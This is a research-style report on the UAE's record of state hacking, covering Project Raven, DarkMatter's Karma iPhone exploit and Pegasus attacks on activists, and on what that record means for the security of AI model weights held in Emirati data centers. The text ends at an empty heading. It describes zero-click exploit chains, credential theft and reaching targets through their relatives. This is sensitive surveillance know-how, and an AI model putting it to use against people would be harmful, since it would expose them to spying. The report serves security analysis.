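# The UAE's record of hacking and surveillance, and what it means for AI models hosted there

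## What is being hosted in the UAE, and who controls the buildings?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest groups of data centers for artificial intelligence outside the United States, and American companies plan to run their AI models there. G42, an Emirati technology company, owns the site and is constructing the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser. Researchers, journalists and courts have documented how the UAE and other Gulf governments hacked phones and computers, including those of people in allied countries. Anyone who runs a valuable AI model in the UAE therefore has to consider whether the UAE, as the host state, might steal a copy.

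### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer.

A copy of the weights is worth so much because it contains the result of all the spending that came before it. A 2024 study of weight security by RAND, a US research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both have long since been overtaken. Someone who wanted to rebuild such a model would need the chips, the training data and the unpublished improvements in method as well as the money. Someone who stole the weights would need only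 the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words, which make about 750 words. It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might even work it out from the weights.

Nobody can take back a leaked model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked, citing leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

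Weights do have one property that helps the defender: they are a single digital object. The largest models take up terabytes, so a copy on its way out over a network is large enough for a watchful operator to notice, though a thief with physical access could carry it on a few storage drives. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, contrasted weights with research know-how, which is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can put weights on a few well-guarded servers; it can't do that with what its staff know. (The two overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the methods that went into them.)

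Serving customers makes this harder. When a question arrives, software in the data center splits the text into tokens, turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, a process called inference. Every token depends on the weights, so they have to be in the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. The company can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips ordinarily compute on the decrypted numbers.

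Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives the commercial reason for running a model near its users instead of keeping the weights in the United States and sending the answers abroad by cable. Users notice delay, and a nearby data center reduces it and saves bandwidth. Location matters much less for training, so the ordinary business case for a data center in the Gulf is strongest for inference, which puts a finished model there. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in chip memory, adds that inference tends to spread a model over rented chips, shared buildings and distant sites, and that the same version of the weights stays in service for millions of requests. An intruder who fails once can therefore try again to steal the same file.

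A government that can already rent a model would still have reason to steal a copy if it had uses in mind that the developer would forbid. The UAE is a large and willing customer. Under its agreement with OpenAI, it was to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. But a customer works through the developer's system, where the developer can watch for misuse, have the model refuse requests and close the account. The holder of a copy faces none of these controls and can also retrain the model to drop its refusals.

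### The campus and its first phase

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a planned 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, running on nuclear, solar and gas power. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, and Zanon (2026) wrote in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the finished campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The two governments reserved the computing power for the big US cloud companies and approved cloud providers. They also stressed that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

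The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 announced a week later with OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It costs $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an analysis for a Georgetown University research center, wrote that this phase was expected to use around 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which would rival the largest AI installations anywhere.

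The UAE and the United States both had reasons beyond computing power. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes AI as the Gulf states' hedge against declining oil income and says they can offer capital, cheap energy and a position between three continents in exchange. They could also build quickly. A model cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimated that connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the Iran war, slightly less than in the United States. The US government wanted the region to use American rather than Chinese technology. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia's chips.

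Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had accumulated computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and held US licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It was using these chips to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. If the chips were computing the answers rather than passing requests on to another country, the weights of leading American models were in Emirati data centers well before the campus was ready. Stargate UAE raises the stakes of keeping such weights secure.

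### Who does what

According to the announcements, G42 builds the facilities and American companies operate them. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a notice on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes the project as "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle." The Commerce Department describes the arrangement a little more loosely, with G42 building the campus and several US companies operating it in partnership.

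To "operate" a data center can mean running the computers (loading the models, managing the cloud software and deciding which customers get access) or running the building (its power, cooling and physical access). Chavez writes that G42 reportedly owns and funds Stargate UAE, and that its data center subsidiary, Khazna, probably designs and builds it. He expects OpenAI, Oracle and others to supply and run the models and cloud services. He describes the UAE as running the facilities and controlling the physical infrastructure through G42. In October 2025, he described the details of how the partners would govern operations as still pending.

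Control of the building matters more for the security of model weights than the headline arrangement suggests, because an American company can control all the passwords and software on a machine while someone else decides who can get near it. How much an attacker could do with that access is a complicated technical question, but a tenant clearly has less protection than a company that owns its building in its own country.

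Microsoft's arrangement looks similar but is more extensively documented. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside G42 data centers, and since 2024 a binding agreement has committed both companies to standards for cybersecurity, physical security and export controls. Microsoft also bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and took a seat on its board. Chavez compared the Gulf projects and found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE. He also noted that the Microsoft agreement appeared to cover only systems that Microsoft itself operates. He wrote before the US export rule of July 2026, so his account of licensing is out of date, but his account of ownership still agrees with later reporting.

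According to Chavez, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year under the preliminary agreement of 2025. He expected about 400,000 to go to American firms working in the UAE and 100,000 to systems that G42 operates itself. RAND's first condition for using stolen weights was having enough computing power to run them, and G42 would have many times that amount on its own premises. However, the expected license terms included logging, audits and a US right of inspection, so secret use of those chips would carry some risk of discovery.

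### Construction at the end of 2026

By December 2026 Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test the site's equipment before putting it into service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj (2026), *UAE–US AI Campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and a twenty-fifth of the campus's, and the rest may not follow the original plan. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that houses US troops. In September, people familiar with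 the project told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that officials now expected to spread the later phases over several locations across the country. They said officials were also considering underground halls, interceptors against drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the project's specifics under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final design.

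Redesigning the data centers to withstand missiles would not protect them from spies, and in some respects it would make spying harder to prevent. If American companies serve the same model from five sites instead of one, they have to guard five buildings and five sets of chips holding the weights. Air defenses and hardened shelters also bring the host's armed forces closer to the machines. These drawbacks don't make dispersal a mistake, because a bombed data center can't serve a model at all, but the companies would depend on the Emirati state for protection even more than under the 2025 plan.

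### The landlord and the security adviser

G42 was founded in 2018. Soliman calls it the UAE's sovereign AI champion, and Microsoft describes it in nearly the same words. It is state-linked because a senior official, Sheikh Tahnoun, controls it. He is the president's brother and national security adviser, and mohamedbinzayed.ae lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the council that oversees AI. Microsoft's minority stake does not change this control much; Chavez describes G42 as effectively under UAE control.

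In most countries, a security service that wanted something from a data center would have to go to the company that owns it, with a court order or an informal request. The company could resist, and might warn its tenant, because its interest in keeping customers differs from the state's interest in access. Brookings points out that even close allies can have laws that compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, so foreign hosting always involves some exposure of this kind. The exposure is greater in the UAE because Sheikh Tahnoun has authority on both sides of such a request. G42 is his company, and he advises the state on security.

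Because he holds both roles, tenants lack a barrier that they could usually count on elsewhere. This is not evidence that he has used one role to serve the other, or intends to. The roles also give him a motive for restraint, since G42's whole position depends on American chips and tenants, and a theft that came to light would put both at risk.

Much of the public worry about Gulf data centers has been about China rather than the host state. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quoted RAND researcher Yusuf Mahmood, who expected model weights to be "significantly harder" to secure if American companies build abroad. Experts in the article feared that China would steal them. China would have to break in or find an insider, whereas the host state already has its own people at the site, backed by its own law. Its past conduct is therefore worth examining separately.

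That conduct has mostly involved individuals' phones and computers. Spyware is software that someone secretly places on a device to copy its contents or listen through it. Its operator is the government customer that runs it, not the company that sold it. Attribution means showing who was behind an attack. Careful investigators state how confident they are, because the traces on a phone may identify the spyware beyond reasonable doubt but leave its operator uncertain. A government that hacks a dissident's phone has shown something about its capabilities and what it is willing to do, but a phone is a very different target from a guarded cluster of AI chips in a building that the government's own security adviser controls. How much should the UAE's hacking record count against the safety of model weights kept on its soil?

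## What were Project Raven and DarkMatter?

Project Raven was a hacking team in the UAE that broke into phones, computers and online accounts for the country's intelligence agencies. Americans who had served in the US military and intelligence agencies managed much of the work, first at CyberPoint, an American contractor, and from early 2016 at DarkMatter, an Emirati technology company. The UAE has also bought finished spyware from foreign firms, but with Raven it built its own hacking capability. Three of the managers admitted under oath how they did it.

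Their admissions are in a factual statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which the men signed in September 2021. The statement uses labels such as "U.A.E. CO" in place of company and agency names. The U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), part of a separate settlement over the same conduct, names CyberPoint and DarkMatter. What the team could do and whom it worked for are therefore well established. Whom it hacked is somewhat less certain, because that evidence comes mostly from Reuters, whose reporters interviewed former members and read program documents, and from a lawsuit that has not reached trial.

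### The American contractor

*Prosecuting Project Raven*, by former Justice Department lawyers Van Grack and Folio (2021), uses Reuters reporting to trace the project's origins. In 2009 the UAE hired the Baltimore-based company CyberPoint to help develop and run its cyber programs. The country was then setting up the National Electronic Security Authority, its equivalent of the US National Security Agency. CyberPoint assigned more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives to the work. Outwardly, they were there to help the UAE defend itself against terrorism. Nine former members told Reuters that new employees then had a second briefing, where they learned that their real job was to break into other people's systems to collect intelligence.

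Doing this for a foreign government was not necessarily illegal. US arms-export rules cover services as well as weapons and treat some intelligence-gathering software as military equipment. An American who helps a foreign government build or operate such software needs a license from the State Department, and CyberPoint had one. According to Van Grack and Folio, the license allowed CyberPoint to collect information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE but not to target US persons, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

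Accounts differ on what the license allowed. Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi activist who is suing DarkMatter, alleges that the license covered only defensive services. *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, by the federal judge in her case (Immergut, 2025), repeats this claim without ruling on it. But the three managers and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed that staff could lawfully provide the hacking services in CyberPoint's contract if they kept to the license. Their account is more believable because it matches the license wording that Van Grack and Folio quote. The United States had evidently let a contractor help the UAE spy on foreigners, provided that it did not spy on Americans.

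Former members said that the team began collecting Americans' communications anyway. Van Grack and Folio cite a report that these included emails of Michelle Obama, then the first lady, and a former member dated that collection to the CyberPoint years. Some members raised concerns and helped write a policy on collecting and storing such material, but their colleagues did not always follow it.

### The move to DarkMatter

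In late 2015 the team learned that DarkMatter was taking over, and the UAE moved its contracts between December and February. Van Grack and Folio suggest that the timing may have been related to the complaints about collecting Americans' data. Some members left. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, the three men who later settled with prosecutors, were among those who stayed. All three had served in the US armed forces. News reports usually call them former intelligence operatives, although Gericke never worked for the intelligence agencies.

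CyberPoint warned them, in writing and in person, that its license would not cover them at DarkMatter and that they would need their own. None of them applied for one. The U.S. Department of State later wrote that it would have refused a license for some of what they later did.

The new group, called Cyber Intelligence-Operations (CIO), stayed in the same building and used the same terminals and computer infrastructure. In January and February 2016, CyberPoint and DarkMatter employees worked side by side. CyberPoint told its people not to share licensed information with DarkMatter. Baier, Adams and Gericke later said they kept using that information for hacking operations, and that CIO managers got CyberPoint employees, including some who objected, to reveal more of it.

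DarkMatter offered higher pay and a bigger budget for hacking. It was also a foreign company, so US law did not bind it directly the way it had bound CyberPoint. The Americans it employed were still subject to US law wherever they lived, and prosecutors eventually based their case on this.

### Who gave the orders

Foreign employees carried out the hacking, and Emirati agencies decided what they wanted from it. Baier, the senior American, took orders from one agency's leaders and reported to them. Adams, director of cyber operations for most of 2016, handled operations against targets that the agency had approved. CIO passed the stolen data to government agencies for further analysis, and some of the agencies' staff worked in the building. The Americans still had a good deal of discretion. Baier helped shape the group's strategy, oversaw the purchase and development of hacking tools, and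 supervised operations.

DarkMatter acted partly as an employer. Witnesses in Alhathloul's lawsuit testified that the company had "seconded", or lent, the three managers to CIO, which the witnesses described as a government group. The managers kept their DarkMatter email addresses and employee benefits and never changed buildings. DarkMatter's lawyers have argued that even if the company bought technology for a government body, it would not have known what the technology was for. Immergut left that question for a later stage of the case.

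A state agency directed a hacking unit made up of DarkMatter employees, although the company was privately held and described the Emirati businessman Faisal al-Bannai as its only beneficial shareholder. Anyone assessing the company from its list of shareholders would have learned very little about who controlled the hacking.

### Whom the team hacked

The first targets were members of the Islamic State. According to Van Grack and Folio's summary of the Reuters reporting, the list later grew to include foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. Schectman and Bing, who broke the story for Reuters, wrote in *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE* (2021) that the team worked at the behest of the UAE's monarchy. In their sworn statement, the three managers named no victims but admitted that CIO's work gave access to data from thousands of targets around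 the world, including companies and governments as well as individuals.

They also admitted that CIO reached some targets by hacking the people around them, such as relatives, associates and employees. Reuters reported a case that fits this description, involving Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist sentenced to ten years in prison after a secret trial in 2017. Program documents reviewed by Reuters showed that by June 2017 the team had broken into the phone of his wife, Nadia, and given her the code name Purple Egret. A passage from the Reuters report appears in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020), a decision by the maker of the Firefox browser about whether to trust DarkMatter.

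Former DarkMatter employees disagree about whether the team deliberately targeted Americans. Lori Stroud, a former member of the team, and several American colleagues told Reuters that they saw it do so under DarkMatter. Daniel Wolford, another former employee, told the technology site Ars Technica in 2019 that "we did not hack Americans." He said that drawing up a target list was part of a training exercise for the Emiratis.

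In 2021 the managers acknowledged that their systems had taken data from computers and servers in the United States. When Alhathloul's lawyers questioned them in 2024, they said CIO had a policy of not hacking any device it found to be in the country. Immergut gave this little weight, because nobody had produced a written copy of the policy and Baier recalled at least one "inadvertent collection" from a US device. She added that CIO could only have followed such a policy if it knew where devices were. The 2021 admission does not show how many Americans the team hacked or whether it singled them out, because a device in the United States may belong to a foreigner and an American may carry a phone abroad.

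The part of the record most relevant to model weights involves American technology companies. CIO obtained login details and authentication tokens (the digital passes that keep a user signed in) for the services of at least two large US companies, and used them to get into accounts, servers and computers that the companies operated. The managers described using stolen logins to reach customers' data, which is much easier than breaking into a company's most heavily guarded systems. They did not describe any theft of the companies' own secrets.

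### Alhathloul's lawsuit

Alhathloul is known for campaigning against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving and its male guardianship system. She alleges that DarkMatter and the three managers hacked her iPhone in 2017 and copied data from it while she was in the United States to speak at a conference. Emirati officers arrested her in March 2018. Her lawyers at the Center for Justice and Accountability write on their page *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes* that within hours, agents took her to an airport and sent her to Saudi Arabia. She says that Saudi officials tortured her there and that her interrogators mentioned details of her private communications. Reuters reported in 2019 that she was a target with the code name Purple Sword.

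In August 2025 Judge Immergut allowed the plaintiff's claims under the main US anti-hacking law to go ahead. EFF, the digital rights group that also represents her, said no human rights case of this kind had got so far under that law before. The judge dismissed a separate claim that the three men had taken part in persecution amounting to a crime against humanity, citing serious foreign policy concerns. At this stage of a lawsuit, a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so the ruling does not establish that DarkMatter hacked her.

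In its answer to the complaint, DarkMatter Group (2025) denied nearly all of the allegations, including that it had taken over Project Raven, bought hacking tools or hacked Alhathloul's phone. It admitted that Baier, Adams and Gericke had been its employees and that Baier had held supervisory posts from about January 2016 to November 2019. The general denials are hard to believe, because its former managers swore to much of this conduct and the State Department named DarkMatter as the company involved. The denial about Alhathloul is harder to dismiss, because the managers' statement does not mention her.

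The dates may also be a problem for Alhathloul's lawyers. The team's main phone-hacking tool became much less effective in August 2017, and her trip to the United States began in late November. If the team used that tool, she will probably have to show that they hacked her phone before the change or that it was still vulnerable afterward.

### Karma

The tool, called Karma, used flaws in Apple's messaging service to infect iPhones without their owners doing anything, which is known as a zero-click attack. Avoiding suspicious links does not protect against this kind of attack, and the victim may see no sign of it.

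DarkMatter bought exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, from two American companies instead of finding the flaws itself. Baier paid the first company about $750,000 in May 2016. In October he paid the second more than $1.3 million for a better exploit, along with other tools and maintenance. As sold, each exploit could open a way into a phone but did not collect anything by itself, and the target or Apple might have traced the intrusion to its source. The first also caused a visible notification on the victim's phone. CIO's staff modified the exploits and combined them with other software so that the system copied data automatically and hid where the attack came from.

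The second version worked in 90 to 95 percent of attempts, according to the managers' statement. It also collected login details, which CIO used to enter victims' online accounts, so one infected phone could expose a lot of material stored elsewhere.

Karma was aimed at chosen individuals, though some descriptions make it sound like mass surveillance. The U.S. Department of State wrote of systems designed to access "tens of millions of devices", but this was the number of phones that Karma could have attacked. The managers admitted to thousands of operations using the two versions, which is still many for a targeted tool.

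Apple's software updates made both versions of Karma much less effective. The first update came in September 2016, about four months after DarkMatter bought the first exploit, and the second in August 2017, ten months after the second purchase. Karma still worked on phones whose owners had not installed the updates. A government that relies on software flaws has to keep finding or buying new ones.

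### The 2021 agreement

Prosecutors charged Baier, Adams and Gericke with conspiring to break the arms-export rules and conspiring to commit computer and access-device fraud. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, the men admitted the facts and the government promised to drop the charges after three years if they complied. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. These sums match the minimum that the statement says each man gained from the work after US federal income tax, so the penalties took back their earnings with little or no additional fine. Nobody else could pay for them without the government's consent, and the agreement specifically barred the UAE's rulers and their families from doing so.

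The agreement also limited their future work. They gave up their American and Emirati security clearances and may never seek another from the United States. They may never work for the UAE's police, military or intelligence services, or for any company that does hacking for them. For the three years of the agreement, they needed approval before taking any job that involved hacking, and they had to cooperate with the FBI. In 2022 they also settled with the State Department, which barred them for at least three years from any business covered by the arms-export rules. Baier neither admitted nor denied the department's allegations in that settlement, so it is weaker evidence than the previous year's sworn statement.

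The terms were lenient for men who had ignored explicit warnings. Van Grack and Folio attribute this to weaknesses in the case. Some of the worst conduct had reportedly begun at CyberPoint, under a US license, so the defendants could have argued that they thought they were continuing lawful work. Many other Americans had done similar things, and prosecutors would have struggled to explain why they had singled out these three. Van Grack and Folio see the agreement as a warning that the next people to do this could expect harsher treatment. The case was the first in which the department charged hacking as a violation of the arms-export rules.

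Prosecutors charged neither DarkMatter nor any Emirati official, so the people who ordered and paid for the hacking faced no penalty in this case.

### Why browser makers refused to trust DarkMatter

While part of DarkMatter was hacking phones, another part wanted web browsers to trust it as a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. The browser checks the certificate to make sure it has reached the real bank. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. An authority on the list can normally vouch for any website, so a dishonest one could issue a false certificate for, say, an email service. A spy who controlled part of the network could then pose as that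 service and read the traffic.

In December 2017, DarkMatter asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to add it to its list of trusted certificate authorities. Firefox already accepted DarkMatter's certificates indirectly, because QuoVadis, an established authority, had vouched for the company. After Reuters reported on Project Raven in early 2019, *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019) opened a public discussion on whether to refuse the request and withdraw the existing trust. Thayer, the Mozilla manager responsible for these decisions, wrote that he knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but considered misuse likely given the credible evidence of spying. In July he decided to take both steps. Later that month, *DarkMatter CAs in Google Chrome and Android* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Google would do the same.

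The company appealed. By then it was moving the certificate business to an affiliate, Digital Trust, whose *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019) called the press allegations baseless. It said that nobody had found the company in breach of the law in any country where it operated, that independent auditors had approved its certificate business two years running, and that it had entered its website certificates in public logs, where outsiders can look for false ones. It also argued that the certificate business was legally separate from the security business. It accused Mozilla of conflicts of interest, since some people in the discussion worked for competitors, and of discriminating against the company because it was Emirati.

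A committee of senior Mozilla engineers rejected the appeal in February 2020. Rescorla wrote for the committee that passing audits was "a floor, not a ceiling" and that the decision had to depend on the risk to users. The legal separation of the two businesses did not reassure the committee, because al-Bannai controlled both. The committee also rejected the claim that people in the UAE would suffer, because Digital Trust could still issue certificates locally under the supervision of a trusted authority, as long as that authority held the private keys and checked who owned each web address.

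The committee asked only whether Thayer had acted reasonably in believing the press reports over the company's denials; it did not investigate Project Raven itself. The 2021 admissions have since made his decision look better. The managers acknowledged that CIO had created hundreds of accounts with US companies under false identities and had used fictitious or fraudulently obtained identities to get servers. At the time, the same owner also had a business that was asking browser makers to trust it to verify identities.

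AI companies now face a similar choice in the UAE, but refusing was easier for Mozilla because its users lost almost nothing when plenty of other certificate authorities were available. The companies and the UAE would lose far more if the companies refused to put AI models in Emirati data centers, so Mozilla's reasoning about the risk is a better guide for them than its decision to refuse.

### What became of the company and its people

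DarkMatter still exists, at least as a defendant, and its American lawyers were making court filings in October 2025. Its best-documented successor is Digital Trust, which took over the certificate business. DarkMatter confirmed that al-Bannai controlled Digital Trust. By 2021 a company called Digital14 had taken over DarkMatter's cybersecurity activities and was selling its secure communications system, Katim. None of this shows where the hacking unit went. The managers' statement covers nothing after November 2019, so it doesn't show whether CIO's work continued. Gericke became chief technology officer of ExpressVPN, which sells software for private browsing.

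G42 may be connected to DarkMatter through ToTok, a messaging app that became popular in the UAE in 2019. That December, The New York Times reported that Emirati intelligence was using the app to spy on its users and that the firm behind it was a front for DarkMatter. ToTok's developers denied the spying, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Other reports named G42 as the app's only registered shareholder. If these reports are correct, G42, which owns the AI campus, once owned an app linked to DarkMatter. That would be a good reason to ask G42 questions, but a stake in the app does not mean that G42 took over Raven's staff or tools.

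### Hiring as a route to capability

The three managers and the prosecutors agreed in the factual statement that DarkMatter did not have enough expertise to carry out hacking operations before it recruited CyberPoint's people. Within about a year of that recruitment, DarkMatter's staff had a tool that could break into most of the iPhones they targeted.

This was cheap by the standards of government spending. The two exploits together cost a little over $2 million. Baier, the most senior American, made at least $750,000 after federal tax from four years' work. Van Grack and Folio point out that the buyer of an exploit still needs to know how to use it, and both of the exploits used for Karma needed considerable work before they were useful for spying. People who knew how to turn a flaw into a reliable operation were scarce, and the United States had paid to train many of them.

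Months before the 2021 agreement, the CIA pointed out that foreign governments were increasingly hiring former American operatives, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme*. Prosecutions may discourage Americans from taking such jobs, but they will do less to stop the recruitment of other foreigners. CIO was already hiring people who were neither American nor Emirati.

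Hiring foreign experts also makes secrets harder to keep. Former members of the team talked to reporters, and some cooperated with the investigation. Much of what the public knows about Raven comes from foreign employees who could go home. If the UAE wanted to steal something as valuable as a leading AI model, it would have to consider that the specialists it brought in might later describe the theft to the FBI. It could instead rely on its own citizens, some of whom worked alongside CIO for years, but how much they learned there is not publicly known.

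DarkMatter went from too little expertise to thousands of operations in under four years, mostly by paying well, so it is risky to judge what the UAE could do from the skills of its own workforce at any given moment. Recruiting for an attack on model weights might be harder, because the UAE would need people who understand AI chips and data center security, and they are in great demand for legitimate work. Karma would be of little direct use against a data center, but a tool like it could be used on the phones of the people who run one. CIO's practice of reaching a target through employees and relatives would also work as well against an engineer as against an activist.

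## What has the UAE used purchased spyware for?

The UAE has bought spyware from European and Israeli companies and has also built its own. Investigators have linked Emirati operators to attacks on activists, journalists at a rival country's news network, the former wife of Dubai's ruler and, less certainly, on the British prime minister's office. Most of these cases involve Pegasus, phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Much of the evidence comes from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists.

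### What Pegasus gives its operator

Only governments can buy Pegasus. NSO's chief executive swore in a US lawsuit that all its customers were sovereign states and their intelligence and police agencies. McFarlane (2021) relied on that declaration in an English family court judgment, *Re Al M (Fact-finding)*, and put the price of a contract in the tens of millions of dollars. Israel has to approve the export licenses, so each sale is partly a diplomatic decision. A New York Times investigation found that NSO's deals helped Israel reach the Abraham Accords, its agreements with the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco, according to an article on the website of the Munk School, which houses Citizen Lab. The UAE apparently became a customer in 2013, well before those agreements, according to Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020).

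Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) summarizes how the system works, using documents that appear to be NSO's own. They came to light in 2015, when the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian competitor, were leaked. The operator sends the target a text message with a link, or a special message that makes the phone open the link by itself. The phone then contacts a relay server, which passes the request to an installation server on the operator's premises. That server identifies the type of phone and sends back a suitable exploit. If the attempt fails, the phone's browser goes to a harmless website so that the target suspects nothing. If it succeeds, the stolen data travels back through a chain of relays, which hide the government's identity, and staff view it on a workstation. NSO later moved toward zero-click attacks that leave no suspicious message behind.

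The spyware's operator can read texts, emails and messages in apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, record calls, switch on the microphone and camera, and track the phone's location. The spyware also copies contacts, calendars and saved passwords. It can delete itself when discovery seems likely, because its designers valued secrecy over continued access.

The government chooses the targets and runs the system, but the supplier keeps some control. NSO gives each customer its own relay servers, and this separation helps researchers tell which infections belong to the same operator. The company can also block access to particular phones or shut a customer's system down, as it told the English court it had done in 2020. A government that buys Pegasus doesn't have to develop its own spyware, but it depends on a foreign company that may find out how the government uses it.

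### Ahmed Mansoor

Ahmed Mansoor, the activist whose wife's phone Project Raven later broke into, received two text messages on August 10 and 11, 2016. Each promised "new secrets" about torture in Emirati prisons and contained a link. Mansoor sent the messages to Citizen Lab instead of clicking the links.

The researchers recognized the web address because they had already mapped 237 servers they suspected belonged to NSO's system. They opened the link on one of their own iPhones. The browser showed a blank page and closed after about ten seconds, while spyware installed itself in the background. Several hundred labels in the spyware's files contained the word "Pegasus". The attack combined three flaws that Apple didn't know about. The first let the attacker run code in the browser, the second revealed where the core of the operating system sat in memory, and the third let the attacker take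 over that core and install software without Apple's approval. A company that trades in such flaws had paid $1 million for a similar set the year before. Apple fixed the three flaws about ten days after the researchers reported them.

Citizen Lab named the UAE government as the "likely operator", citing the cost of the flaws, the fact that only governments could buy the spyware, and earlier Emirati attacks on Mansoor. This evidence is circumstantial, but few other governments would have spent so much to hack the phone of a man whom the UAE had banned from traveling. DarkMatter had bought the first exploit for Karma that May, so if the UAE sent the messages, its agencies were using a purchased system and one of their own at the same time.

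Mansoor had been targeted with commercial spyware before. In March 2011 he received spyware from FinFisher, a company based in Germany and the UK, disguised as a copy of a pro-democracy petition he had signed. He noticed that the file was a program and did not open it. In July 2012 a Word document infected his laptop with Hacking Team's spyware, and attackers broke into his email soon afterward. The spyware sent information from the laptop to an Emirati intelligence agency that apparently operated under the office of Sheikh Tahnoun, who now controls G42. Citizen Lab did not say that he ordered the attack or knew about it. Citizen Lab (2016) reported separately that the agency had a license to monitor 1,100 devices at once.

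### Stealth Falcon

A group that Citizen Lab named Stealth Falcon attacked Emirati activists, journalists and dissidents between 2012 and 2016. The group probably wrote its main spyware itself, but it also seems to have used Pegasus, which is sold commercially.

Rori Donaghy, a journalist in London, had published articles based on leaked emails involving members of the UAE government. In November 2015 an organization called The Right to Fight invited him by email to join a panel of human rights experts. Donaghy was suspicious and contacted Citizen Lab, which found no sign that the organization existed and asked him to keep writing back. The sender eventually supplied a Word document with a fake security notice telling him to enable macros, small programs in the document that would have given the attackers control of his computer. Two years earlier, someone posing as an invented journalist,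 Andrew Dwight, had also written to Donaghy, who replied and offered to meet him.

The group was better at deception than at programming. Its links went through a website that examined each visitor's computer, looked for antivirus software and tried to unmask people using Tor, a browser designed for anonymity. The code was more than two years old when Donaghy received his invitation, and it could no longer unmask Tor users. One link led to an error page because someone had mistyped an address.

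Citizen Lab found public tweets from Stealth Falcon aimed at 27 targets, 24 of whom had obvious ties to the UAE. At least six of the accounts appeared to belong to people whom the Emirati authorities had arrested, sought or convicted in their absence because of their tweets. The researchers also traced the group's methods to links sent from an activist's Twitter account in December 2012, when the government seems to have controlled it. They called this evidence circumstantial. Deibert (2016), Citizen Lab's director, agreed in *A Stealth Falcon Quietly Snatches Its Twitter Prey* that there was no "smoking gun", but he thought the evidence strongly suggested that the UAE was responsible.

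The researchers connected Stealth Falcon with Pegasus through an email address that someone had used for one of Stealth Falcon's servers and for three imitations of an Arabic website critical of the region's governments. Each imitation contained an almost invisible frame that loaded a page from another server. The researchers searched the internet for servers that behaved like that one and found 237, which they later linked to NSO. That is why they quickly recognized the web address in Mansoor's messages.

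### Al Jazeera and Rania Dridi

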